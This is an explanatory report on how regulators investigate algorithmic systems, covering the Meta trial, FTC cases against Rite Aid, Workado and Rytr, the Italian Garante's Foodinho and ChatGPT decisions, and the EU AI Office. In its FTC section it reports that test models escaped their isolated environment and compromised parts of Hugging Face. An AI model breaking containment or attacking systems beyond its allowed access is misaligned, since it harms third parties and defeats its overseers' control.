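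Meta publishes reports on the "prevalence" of content that breaks its rules. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, testified that these figures reflect Meta's ability to detect problems more than how often users encounter them. The judge agreed that the reports did not adequately disclose the risks to young people. TikTok's count of removed videos, which the company used to support its risk ratings, has a similar weakness.

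Written requests are better than discovery for some purposes. X's answers to the European Commission contained the staffing figures that showed how little time its reviewers could spend on each account. A regulator can also ask a company to calculate a number that no employee has written down, while discovery mostly finds what already exists. The Commission can demand internal documents too, as it did from X in January 2025, but it can interview people only with their consent, whereas New Mexico could question Meta's witnesses under oath.

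Lawyers pick the most damaging lines from a company's archive, and many of the documents in this case were several years old. At trial, the company can respond with its own documents and witnesses, largely in public. This trial's transcript is more than 21,000 pages long. By contrast, the Commission's preliminary findings on Instagram and Facebook are still confidential.

Discovery also depends on the court not dismissing the lawsuit first. Biedscheid first rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in May 2024, almost two years before the trial. If he had accepted it, New Mexico might never have obtained the documents or had a chance to use them. The Commission, by contrast, can send a request for information before it opens a case.

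## The US Federal Trade Commission: from Rite Aid to OpenAI and Anthropic

New Mexico beat Meta at trial with a state consumer protection law. The FTC enforces the federal counterpart, Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices and does not mention algorithms. The agency has applied it to Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that relied on faulty facial recognition, and to small companies that sell AI tools. It has been demanding information from the largest AI developers since 2023, but it has not announced charges against OpenAI or Anthropic.

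### How Rite Aid used facial recognition

Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. In December 2023 the FTC (2023) filed a complaint in a federal court in Pennsylvania, along with a settlement Rite Aid had accepted. No judge tested the allegations, but many rest on Rite Aid's own records.

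Rite Aid got the software from two vendors, one after the other. Its staff photographed suspects or used stills from security cameras, and added the images to a watchlist. The company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Cameras then photographed customers as they came in, and the software compared each face with the watchlist. It gave each possible match a confidence score, a measure of how likely the two photos were to show the same person. If the score passed a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, employees received an alert on their phones.

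The alert showed both photos and an instruction, but usually not the score, so employees couldn't tell a strong match from one that had barely passed. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

A long watchlist produces false alerts even if the software is rarely wrong about any one pair of faces. Suppose the list has 20,000 people, a shop has 1,000 customers a day, and the software wrongly matches one pair in ten million. The software makes 20 million comparisons a day, so the shop gets about two false alerts daily. If the software compared customers only with the 100 people the shop's own staff had added, the shop would get about one false alert every 100 days. Rite Aid's software sometimes matched customers with people added by staff at stores thousands of miles away.

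### Errors in the alert records

The FTC could not state what share of the alerts were false, because Rite Aid had not kept track. Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded no outcome for about two thirds of them. They still marked thousands as false, and the times and places of the alerts pointed to many more errors:

- More than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had put the person on the list.
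- More than 2,000 came within a short time of another alert for the same person, in a place too far away for that person to have plausibly reached.
- One photo set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 shops across the country.
- A photo added in the Bronx in May 2020 set off over 1,000 alerts by July, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these, and every one was "Bad Match".

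The first figure is the weakest evidence of error, since a shoplifter can drive 100 miles. The second is much stronger. Nobody can be in New York and Los Angeles in the same hour, so at least one of two such alerts must be wrong, however the software compares faces. But none of these figures gives an overall error rate. The Bronx photo accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in its period, which implies more than 20,000 alerts in total, and nobody knows how many were correct.

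The evidence of racial bias was also indirect, because the FTC did not publish separate error rates for Black and white customers. It found that alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, and that low-scoring alerts were more often wrong. It found the same pattern for people on the watchlist with typically female names. About 80% of Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with facial recognition were in other areas. Even software that was equally accurate for everyone would therefore have exposed non-white customers to more false alerts.

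Employees stopped and searched one customer, an 11-year-old girl, because of a false match. In another case, they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave, although they described the watchlist photo as "a white lady with blonde hair".

### What the FTC had to prove

To call Rite Aid's conduct unfair under Section 5, the FTC had to show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that was not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. It had good evidence of injury. Customers had been searched, accused in front of their families and sent away without their medicines. They could hardly avoid a system they didn't know about, and Rite Aid had told employees not to reveal it. The FTC asserted in its complaint that the benefits did not outweigh the harm, but offered no evidence for this. If Rite Aid had fought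 the case, it could have presented figures on the thefts the system prevented, and the FTC would have needed a fuller answer.

The FTC accused Rite Aid of using facial recognition without taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The most basic step was to find out how accurate it was. The first vendor's contract disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification, yet Rite Aid asked for no test results and did not measure false alerts during its pilot. When it changed vendors, it again asked for no evidence of accuracy, although it knew or should have known about the false matches.

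Rite Aid had sensible rules for the photos, which required even lighting, a neutral expression and no glasses, but its staff regularly broke them. One employee told a vendor that most of the photos from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the crimes happened at night, when the cameras worked worst. One new photo caused "dozens of false alerts" within a day, with an instruction to contact the police.

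Employees were supposed to get one or two hours of training, but Rite Aid rarely checked that they had, and the materials hardly mentioned false matches. When an alert told employees only to observe a person or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing. Rite Aid also kept photos on the watchlist after they had produced many false alerts.

The FTC didn't need the vendors' code because it could prove these failures from contracts, training materials, emails and alert records. The code might have helped explain why the software confused two faces, but the charge concerned Rite Aid's use of a system whose accuracy it had never checked. Poor staff training and low-quality photos would have been problems even with better code. An internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

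This resembles the European Commission's case against Temu, which was also based on a company's failure to examine its own risks. But Section 5 imposes no general duty to write a risk assessment, so the FTC had to connect the missing precautions to a likely injury. It did so using the records of false alerts.

Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations and had stopped using the technology in a limited number of shops before the investigation began. According to the FTC, the company stopped only after learning that journalists were about to publish a story.

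### The order and the deletion of models

The order bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The FTC announced that the company also had to delete its photos and any algorithms developed from them, and direct third parties to do the same. Before Rite Aid deploys any other automated biometric security system, it needs proof that the system is accurate. According to the FTC's guidance for businesses, it must shut the system down if it later has reason to believe that errors are contributing to a risk of harm. Rite Aid must also notify people it adds to a watchlist, answer complaints in writing, and have its chief executive certify compliance every year.

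These terms turn most of the failures in the complaint into specific duties, but they were tested only briefly. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and it closed its last shops in October 2025.

The most unusual term is model deletion, which requires a company to destroy an algorithm or model that it built from unlawfully obtained data or used unlawfully. If a company trains a face recognition model on photos collected without permission, it can then delete the photos and lose very little, because the model no longer needs them. The FTC began ordering companies to delete algorithms to take away that advantage.

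| Year | Company | What the FTC objected to | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data | The data and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
| 2021 | Everalbum, a photo storage company | Misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from closed accounts | Those photos, face data taken without consent, and models trained on users' photos |
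| 2022 | WW, formerly Weight Watchers | Collecting children's data in a diet app without parents' consent | The data and any algorithms derived from it |
| 2023 | Rite Aid | Using facial recognition without reasonable safeguards | The photos and any data, models or algorithms derived from them |

Cambridge Analytica had already collapsed, so the order against it had no effect on its business. Everalbum was still operating and had used customers' photos to develop software it sold to other businesses, so losing a model could harm it. In the first three cases, the FTC objected mainly to how the company had obtained or kept the data. With Rite Aid, it extended the remedy to a company that had used a system carelessly.

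It is less clear how much software this destroyed. The complaint describes how the vendors' software compared faces, but not how the vendors trained it. If they trained it on photos from other sources, deletion would have erased Rite Aid's watchlist but left the vendors free to sell the same software to another chain.

Deletion is also hard to verify, because failing to find a copy of a model doesn't prove that none exists. An inspector with good access could use the training records to list every saved version of the model, then check each place where the company stored one. If investigators suspect that a model still in use came from the forbidden data, they can test it on photos from the deleted set and on similar photos that it could not have learned from. A clearly stronger response to the deleted photos would suggest that the model had trained on them. But the test requires someone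 to have kept a few of those photos, and it works poorly when each photo had little influence on the model. It also can't find a copy that the company has hidden, or easily identify a new model trained to imitate the old one.

In practice, the FTC relies heavily on the company's word and the threat of penalties for breaking the order. Rite Aid's history shows the weakness of this approach. Since 2010, the company had been under a 20-year FTC order on data security that required an outside assessment every two years. The FTC now said Rite Aid had been violating that order since at least 2017. An outside assessor had pointed out some of the problems to the company by January 2022, but the FTC was still demanding the missing documents that December.

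### Workado's 98% accuracy claim

Unlike Rite Aid's vendors, which had refused to promise accuracy, Workado claimed that the AI-text detector it sold could tell human writing from the output of programs such as ChatGPT with over 98% accuracy across all types of text, according to the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged in April 2025 that independent testing on general-purpose content had found an accuracy of 53%.

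Testers can measure the detector's accuracy by running texts of known origin through it and counting the correct answers. With 100 human texts and 100 AI texts, tossing a coin would get about 100 right, while a detector with 53% accuracy would get 106. The testers don't need the detector's code, and they can repeat the test with different texts if the company objects to their choice.

Workado had weak grounds to object. The model behind its detector was trained on abstracts of scholarly articles, although the company had advertised training on blogs and Wikipedia. According to the complaint quoted in Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends*, Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the marketing copy and other plain text that its customers typically submitted. The detector might have done much better on academic abstracts, but Workado had not limited its claim to those.

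This was a deception case, so the FTC had to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, and accuracy is the main reason to buy a detector. It did not have to find a student who had been falsely accused of cheating because of the detector. The Australian case against Trivago worked in much the same way.

The FTC issued its final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order forbids Workado from making claims about the accuracy of its detectors without competent and reliable evidence. Workado may still sell an inaccurate detector if it is honest about the accuracy.

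### The reversal on Rytr

The FTC brought the Workado complaint after Andrew Ferguson, a Republican, replaced Lina Khan, a Democrat, as its chair in January 2025. Under Ferguson, the agency has continued to bring cases about false claims for AI products, but it ended one about a tool that other people might misuse.

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for writing customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC, still under Khan, accused the company of providing the means to deceive consumers and of engaging in an unfair practice. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC argued that the feature had little or no legitimate use, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr settled in December 2024 and accepted a ban on offering such a feature. Ferguson and the other Republican commissioner,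 Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

The FTC cancelled the ban on 22 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025). By then only two of its five seats were filled, both by Republicans. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had directed the agency to review its past orders and change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Cancelling the ban was the first FTC action to carry out that instruction, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

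The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* also explains why the two commissioners thought the original complaint was legally wrong. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published one of the reviews, that Rytr knew of any deception, or that consumers had been harmed. The complaint also acknowledged that a customer could use the generated text honestly, as a first draft to edit. Ferguson argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones.

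The comparison with pencils is persuasive for a general writing assistant, but less so for a feature dedicated to reviews, because it is hard to see why an honest customer would need tens of thousands of them. Still, the evidence did not show how many of the generated reviews had been posted. If Rytr had kept the texts, investigators could have searched for them on shopping sites, counted how many had been presented as the opinions of real buyers, and then asked whether Rytr had noticed.

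By law, the FTC can reopen an order when facts or law have changed or when the public interest requires it. The FTC would normally have had to notify Rytr and give it 30 days to respond, but Rytr agreed to the cancellation. The agency can also use this power to tighten an order, so a company that settles cannot be sure that the terms will stay the same.

### The demands to AI developers

The FTC's first known investigation of a leading AI developer began under Khan. In July 2023 the press published the agency's demand for information from OpenAI, which was about 20 pages long. The FTC asked how OpenAI trained and tested its models, what it did about ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and how a software bug had exposed some users' data that March. The agency does not appear to have announced an outcome.

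In September 2025, under Ferguson, the agency sent orders about companion chatbots to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested for harm to children and teenagers, how they made money from users' engagement, and what they told parents. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel answers for a study without first suspecting any particular company of breaking the law, though what it learns can still lead to a case.

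The 2026 investigation is broader. The FTC launched it in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported that it was already under way when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigation also covers METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*.

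On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, each more than 50 pages long. It demanded marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The agency planned to send demands to outside AI organisations later. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively with the FTC" (Stanciuc 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*).

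On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its spokesperson said people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). That same day, Anthropic was presenting its plans for a stock market listing to investors. It warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to the design of its models.

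The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering a deception case. Investigators could compare what a company told customers about safety with what its incident reports recorded at the time. They would need a claim as definite as Workado's 98%. A court might dismiss "safety is our top priority" as ordinary advertising talk, but a statement that a model cannot leave its test environment is either true or false. In late September, leading AI companies signed a pledge at the White House to police their own development. If a company falsely told the public that it was keeping the pledge, the FTC could also treat that as deception.

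An unfairness case would be harder. The false alerts harmed Rite Aid's customers, but the immediate victim of the Hugging Face breach was another company. The FTC would have to show that consumers suffered substantial injury or were likely to. It might do so if the models had exposed people's personal data, or if the same weakness existed in a product the public uses.

A developer could also cite the Rytr decision and argue that a general-purpose model has many legitimate uses. That defence is reasonable when a criminal misuses a chatbot, but much weaker when the company's own model breaks into a system that nobody asked it to attack.

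Records of past incidents could be as useful in investigating AI developers as Rite Aid's alert records were in its case. But developers create evidence against themselves by logging incidents, and those that log few can look safer than they are. Companies still have some reason to keep good records, because the FTC treated Rite Aid's failure to track errors as part of the violation.

### Contesting a demand and challenging the theory

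A company that receives a civil investigative demand usually negotiates with the FTC's staff over deadlines and the number of documents. If they can't agree, the company normally has 20 days to petition the agency, whose own commissioners decide on the petition. The petition generally becomes public, which a company preparing to sell shares may not want.

If the dispute reaches a federal court, the judge asks whether the agency has authority over the subject, whether the demand is specific enough and whether the documents are reasonably relevant. The FTC can easily pass this test because it doesn't have to show that anyone broke the law. A company has a better chance of narrowing a demand than of blocking it, for example by showing that a request for every message about safety would cover most of what its engineers write.

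The legal theory behind a case is easier to attack, because most FTC cases about algorithms have ended in settlements, which set no court precedent. Rite Aid's 2010 order states that signing it was not an admission of breaking the law. A judge may have to approve a settlement, as in the 2023 case, but does not decide whether the FTC would have won at trial. OpenAI could therefore argue in court that Section 5 does not require the kind of testing the FTC demanded of Rite Aid, and no ruling in that case would prevent it from doing so. It could also point out that the FTC later rejected its own theory against Rytr.

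The agency's priorities are also hard to predict. Ferguson has accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting rules that would protect the leading firms from smaller competitors, but he has also agreed that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. He now co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, which has told companies to report incidents immediately and fix them. He sent 50-page demands to the two best-known developers less than ten months after cancelling the Rytr order as a burden on innovation.

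These positions can be reconciled, because Rytr's users would have done the deceiving and the 2026 incidents involved the developers' own models. But the White House had pushed for action both times. Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain the target of disproportionate government scrutiny. The FTC has named only Anthropic as a recipient of demands for testimony, which gives the complaint some support, but judging whether the agency has singled the company out would require the full list of recipients.

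## Italy's data protection authority, Glovo's rider app and ChatGPT

The FTC needs a court order to make an unwilling company answer its questions. Italy's data protection authority, known as the Garante, can have inspectors search a company's databases and can order the company to stop using people's data. It has used these powers on OpenAI's ChatGPT and on the software that Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the Spanish delivery firm Glovo, uses to manage its riders. The Garante examined Foodinho's software in detail and fined the company. It fined OpenAI three times as much for failings that it could prove without examining the model. A court in Rome annulled the OpenAI fine because the case belonged in Ireland.

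| Company | Decision | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foodinho | June 2021 | €2.6 million | Annulled in 2022, but the highest court overturned the annulment in 2023 |
| Foodinho | November 2024 | €5 million | The Garante gave the company 90 more days to comply |
| OpenAI | November 2024, announced in December | €15 million | Annulled in March 2026 |

### How Foodinho ranked its riders

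The Garante first inspected Foodinho in July 2019. Two years later, it fined the company and ordered it to change the algorithms that managed its 19,000 riders, according to Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021). Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* (2021) notes that this was the Garante's first decision on the algorithmic management of gig workers.

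The second investigation began after Sebastian Galassi, a rider, had a fatal road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while making a delivery. Two days later Glovo sent his account a message that it had been deactivated because he had not complied with the terms and conditions. Foodinho blamed human error. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) instead attributes the message to the design of the system. An employee had disabled the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and the system then sent a standard message, as it did after every change in a rider's status. The fault therefore affected every rider.

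Italy's financial police inspected Foodinho for the Garante three times between December 2022 and July 2023. Employees logged in to the platform in front of the inspectors, who copied data and demanded written answers to whatever the staff could not explain on the spot. The inspectors also obtained the formula for the "excellence score", which decides how early a rider can book shifts. The score combines four measures from the last 28 days on which the rider used the platform. In Florence they had these weights:

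| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Number of orders delivered | 45% |
| Customer ratings | 33% |
| Work in the busiest hours, usually Saturday and Sunday evenings | 17% |
| Not missing booked shifts | 5% |

Suppose one rider gets 5 out of 5 on everything except customer ratings, where she gets 4, so her score is 4.67. Another rider has perfect ratings and never misses a shift, but he looks after his children at weekends and delivers fewer orders. If he gets 2 for orders and 0 for busy hours, his score is 2.8, and he has to choose from the shifts that are left.

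The platform also stretches the scores in each city to fill the whole scale, so a good rider among very good ones can get a low score. If the lowest score in a city is 4 and the highest is 5, a rider with 4.2 ends up with 1.

### Whether a human made the decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made without meaningful human involvement that significantly affect a person. When a company needs such decisions to carry out a contract, it must at least let people ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. To apply Article 22, the Garante had to establish that the score significantly affected riders and that no human was meaningfully involved in the decisions.

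Foodinho said riders were free to book any shift they liked, but its own records showed that some shifts were fully booked, every day in Rome and Milan, so a rider with a low score could lose work. Foodinho had also explained that it penalised missed shifts because missing a shift harmed other riders who would have wanted it.

To show that humans were involved, Foodinho submitted an expert report documenting 198 manual changes across Italy in seven days. The Garante answered that these were changes to scores and shifts after the system had set them, and that the number was tiny for a service with thousands of riders.

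The part of the report on deactivated accounts had a worse flaw. The Garante read the database query that the experts had used to select their records and found that the query picked only those containing an employee's email address in a particular format. It would have left out any account that the system had deactivated by itself, so the report was almost certain to find a human behind every deactivation.

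The experts had also argued that the workload was light enough for people to handle. They counted 3,768 deactivations between 1 March and 20 December 2022, but the inspectors found 6,369 for the whole year, which is nearly 40% more per day. Employees may also have had to deal with some of the 53,861 temporary blocks.

None of this proves that software deactivated a particular rider without human involvement. But the GDPR required Foodinho to demonstrate compliance, so the Garante could reject a report that could not detect the problem.

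Italian law forbids delivery platforms from excluding riders or reducing their work because they turn down orders. Foodinho said it never deactivated accounts for this reason, but in the data behind the report, employees had listed "reassignments" as a reason for deactivation, meaning orders that a rider had passed on or refused. According to Foodinho's training slides, a rider who reassigned every order in a shift also lost the shift's "guaranteed" status. The Garante took this to mean that the rider lost the booking and the work that came with it.

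### What the reverse engineers could and could not see

Outside researchers can investigate a rider app more easily than a company's servers, because part of the software runs on the rider's phone. They can examine the code in a copy of the app to see what it is built to do, and record the data it sends and receives. This form of reverse engineering doesn't depend on records from the company, unlike the expert's work in the Trivago case.

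Claudio Agosti and Gaetano Priori did this with Glovo's rider app after four years of research into the service. AlgorithmWatch reported in *Food delivery service Glovo* that they had found privacy violations and a hidden score on which the company was possibly basing decisions. Agosti, Bronowicka and colleagues (2023) published the work through the European Trade Union Institute and reported the new evidence to the Garante. On 7 July 2023 the Garante received a report about the app, probably theirs, and inspectors returned to Foodinho's office less than three weeks later. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, credits the researchers with helping to uncover some of the violations in *Italian DPA's €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers' rights*.

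This time the inspectors examined the back end, the part of the system that runs on the company's servers. They found a "rating" separate from the excellence score. Foodinho's representatives first said they did not know what it meant, then said it was left over from an older version of the app and that the system gave every rider in Italy the same value, 4.5. The inspectors saw 4.5 in a server response, but they also found a database table of real ratings calculated from customers' feedback. The system produced these ratings for Italian riders, even though Foodinho said it used them only in other countries.

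If this was the researchers' hidden score, they were right that it existed, but the inspection did not show that Foodinho used it to make decisions. A score that is the same for everyone cannot favour one rider over another. Outsiders could not have learned from one phone that every rider had the same score, although comparing many riders' phones might have revealed it. The Garante still found a violation, because Foodinho was processing inaccurate data that it did not need.

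Evidence from outside the company was stronger on tracking, because an app has to send a rider's location from the phone. The inspectors confirmed that the app sent riders' data to three other companies, Google, Braze and mParticle. The app collected riders' location when it was running in the background and, until 22 August 2023, even when they had not opened it. Foodinho found some of these problems only while preparing its answers. For example, its technicians discovered that old code might still be sending data to Google for a service the company no longer used. The Garante treated this ignorance as serious negligence.

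### The orders to Foodinho

The Garante also found that Foodinho had used facial recognition on riders without a valid legal basis, kept their data too long, monitored them without the safeguards in Italian labour law and failed to properly assess the risks of its algorithms. It set the fine at €5 million, or about €137 for each of the 36,545 riders active in 2022.

The orders may matter more than the fine. The Garante banned the facial recognition and told Foodinho to delete the data. Foodinho also had to:

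- let riders obtain a human review of automated decisions, by trained staff who could overrule the algorithm;
- start regular checks of whether its algorithms' results were correct;
- prevent customers' ratings from causing discrimination, and check this again whenever it changed how the algorithm used them;
- stop tracking location when the app was in the background, and show riders when GPS was on.

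The third order addresses discrimination. Foodinho had told riders that their score carried no such risk because the score did not use characteristics such as sex or ethnicity. The Garante replied that customers may rate riders according to how they perceive them, and that measures of delivery performance may disadvantage riders because of their age, sex or health. A court in Palermo had already ruled in November 2023 that three of the four measures in the score, all except customer ratings, were discriminatory.

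Foodinho said the changes were technically complex and obtained an extra 90 days, which gave it 150 days to comply with most of the orders, according to the University of Padua Human Rights Centre. The Garante had good reason to set deadlines, because it found that Foodinho had not significantly changed how it handled riders' data since the 2021 decision. This may be partly because a Milan court annulled that decision in April 2022, and Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, did not overturn the annulment until September 2023. Foodinho then did not take the case back to the lower court, and the 2021 decision became final.

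Glovo's treatment of its riders has since become a criminal matter. In February 2026, prosecutors placed its Italian food delivery arm under judicial supervision over alleged labour exploitation (Ellichipuram, 2026, *Glovo’s Italian food delivery arm placed under judicial supervision*).

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

The Garante acted much faster against ChatGPT. On 20 March 2023 a software bug exposed some users' data, and OpenAI publicly confirmed the incident. On 30 March the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Chiara, 2025). The order did not require OpenAI to switch ChatGPT off, but the service can hardly run without processing what users type. OpenAI blocked access from Italy the next day.

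On 11 April the Garante agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had published a privacy notice, given people a way to keep their data out of training and introduced an age check, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. The Garante also required OpenAI to run an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May.

Critics thought the ban was hasty. Matteo Salvini, Italy's deputy prime minister, called it disproportionate and said almost every online service raises privacy issues. The Garante answered that it did not want to hold back AI, but that companies had to follow the rules on personal data.

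The dates give the critics some support. The Garante imposed the ban ten days after the bug, and the first request for information mentioned in the later court judgment is dated 4 April, five days after the ban. The Garante therefore stopped the processing before it had OpenAI's answers. But users in Italy lost a chatbot for only four weeks, and OpenAI made changes it might otherwise have put off for months. The EU's tests for interim measures against platforms also allow an authority to act before it has a full case.

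### What the Garante could prove without the model

The Garante opened sanction proceedings in January 2024 and adopted its decision on 2 November. Besides the €15 million fine, it ordered a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), the Rome court that heard OpenAI's appeal, lists five violations. An investigator could check each of them without examining the model:

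| Alleged violation | Possible check |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started | Ask for the document and its date |
| It told people too little about how it used their data | Read the privacy policy |
| It had no system to verify users' ages | Try to register as a child |
| It did not notify the Garante of the March 2023 data breach | Search the Garante's own files |
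| It did not carry out the campaign ordered in April 2023 | Compare what OpenAI published with the order |

The allegation about training concerned OpenAI's records and did not require an inspection of the model. The Garante relied on the duty to demonstrate compliance, as it had with Foodinho, so it did not have to show that training on personal data can never be lawful, or find a particular person's data in ChatGPT. This made the allegation easier to prove but limited what it could achieve. If OpenAI had written a careful legal assessment before training, it could have built the same model from the same data, and the Garante would have had to argue about the quality of the assessment.

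The Garante's original order had also raised the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, but none of the five violations concerned it. Accuracy is harder to deal with. Investigators could ask for the birth dates of 200 real people, repeat each question 20 times and count the errors. OpenAI could reply that it warns users about mistakes, and the investigators would then have to decide how accurate the law requires a chatbot to be. Even a clear violation would be difficult to correct, because a language model has no single entry for a birth date that the company could change, as it could in a database. OpenAI told the Garante in April 2023 that it could not yet correct such errors, and offered to let people request deletion instead.

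It is also hard to tell whether a model has retained a particular person's data. If ChatGPT produces someone's unpublished phone number, it may have learned the number in training, guessed it or received it from a user. If ChatGPT refuses to give the number, a filter may be hiding what the model has learned. The training data would be better evidence, but only the developer has all of it. The fine did not resolve these questions, and OpenAI did not have to delete or retrain a model.

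### How the case moved to Ireland

Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company that handles people's data across several EU countries deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main or only EU establishment. This lead authority makes decisions in cooperation with the other countries' authorities. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so each country's authority can act against it.

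| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI founds an Irish subsidiary |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante bans the processing |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante opens sanction proceedings |
| 15 February 2024 | The Irish authority formally recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante adopts the fine |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the whole decision |

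The Garante accepted that Ireland's regulator had become the lead authority and sent it the files on violations the Garante considered ongoing. It kept the files on violations it considered complete before 15 February 2024, arguing that the rules in force at the time of a violation determine which authority may punish it.

Judge Damiana Colla disagreed. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority if the company sets up its main establishment before a final decision. The Board wrote that the issue of a change in lead authority "mainly" concerns continuing violations, and she inferred that it can also arise with completed ones. She also found the Garante's distinction between the two unworkable, because a court would have to examine the violations in detail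 before it knew whether the authority had been entitled to investigate them. Other national authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to Ireland.

The Garante had opened the proceedings lawfully but should have handed them over 20 days later. The judge did not rule on OpenAI's nine other objections, which included challenges to the findings on training and age checks. The annulment therefore does not mean that OpenAI complied with the law, a point the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga made in June, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). OpenAI did not have to pay the fine in the meantime, because the court had suspended it in March 2025 in return for a guarantee of the full amount. The Garante's remaining option was to appeal to the Court of Cassation.

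Foodinho had made a similar defence, arguing that Glovo's Spanish company owned and ran the platform, so the Garante had no authority over it. The Garante replied that Foodinho signed the contracts with Italian riders and decided how to use their data. The Court of Cassation had accepted this reasoning in the 2021 case. The Rome court cited that ruling in OpenAI's case but noted that the cases differed because OpenAI had no company or permanent organisation in Italy.

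The ruling lets a company change its regulator after an investigation has started, even if the first regulator has done most of the work. OpenAI founded its Irish subsidiary six days before the ban, so the timing does not suggest that it went to Ireland to escape the Garante. To keep the case under the ruling, the Garante had to reach a final decision within about nine months of receiving OpenAI's first answers on 19 May 2023. It took more than 17 months, and did not send its next questions until 6 October 2023.

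Under Article 66 of the GDPR, a national authority can still take provisional measures when people's rights need urgent protection, even if another country's authority leads the case. The Garante could therefore order another short ban like the one in 2023, but Ireland's authority would normally decide on any fine for cross-border processing. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes a near-total absence of formal enforcement by data protection authorities against AI developers, and names the Garante's continuing ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek as the notable exception. Under the Rome court's reasoning, a foreign developer facing proceedings in Italy can have them transferred by setting up its main EU establishment in another member state before the Garante reaches a final decision.

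## The AI Office's first information requests to AI developers

Italy's data protection authority lost its case against OpenAI because Ireland's authority had become responsible for the company. The EU's AI Act avoids that kind of dispute by having one body, the European Commission's AI Office, supervise developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Office gained the power to enforce the Act against these developers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first information requests later that month. By 6 December, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings against any of these developers.

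### What the AI Office can demand

The developers' duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the power to enforce them. Every developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks.

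Article 91 allows the AI Office to demand documents and information. If these are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so. An alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, can also lead to an evaluation. Under Article 93 the Commission can require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Christoph points out that the Commission can also make a developer's commitments binding, much as it did with TikTok's commitments about its advertising archive.

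These articles do not let officials search a developer's offices, interview its staff or order it to retain records, all of which the DSA allows. The AI Office therefore depends more on what developers write and how their models behave. It has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which might bring in some internal messages like those New Mexico got from Meta through discovery.

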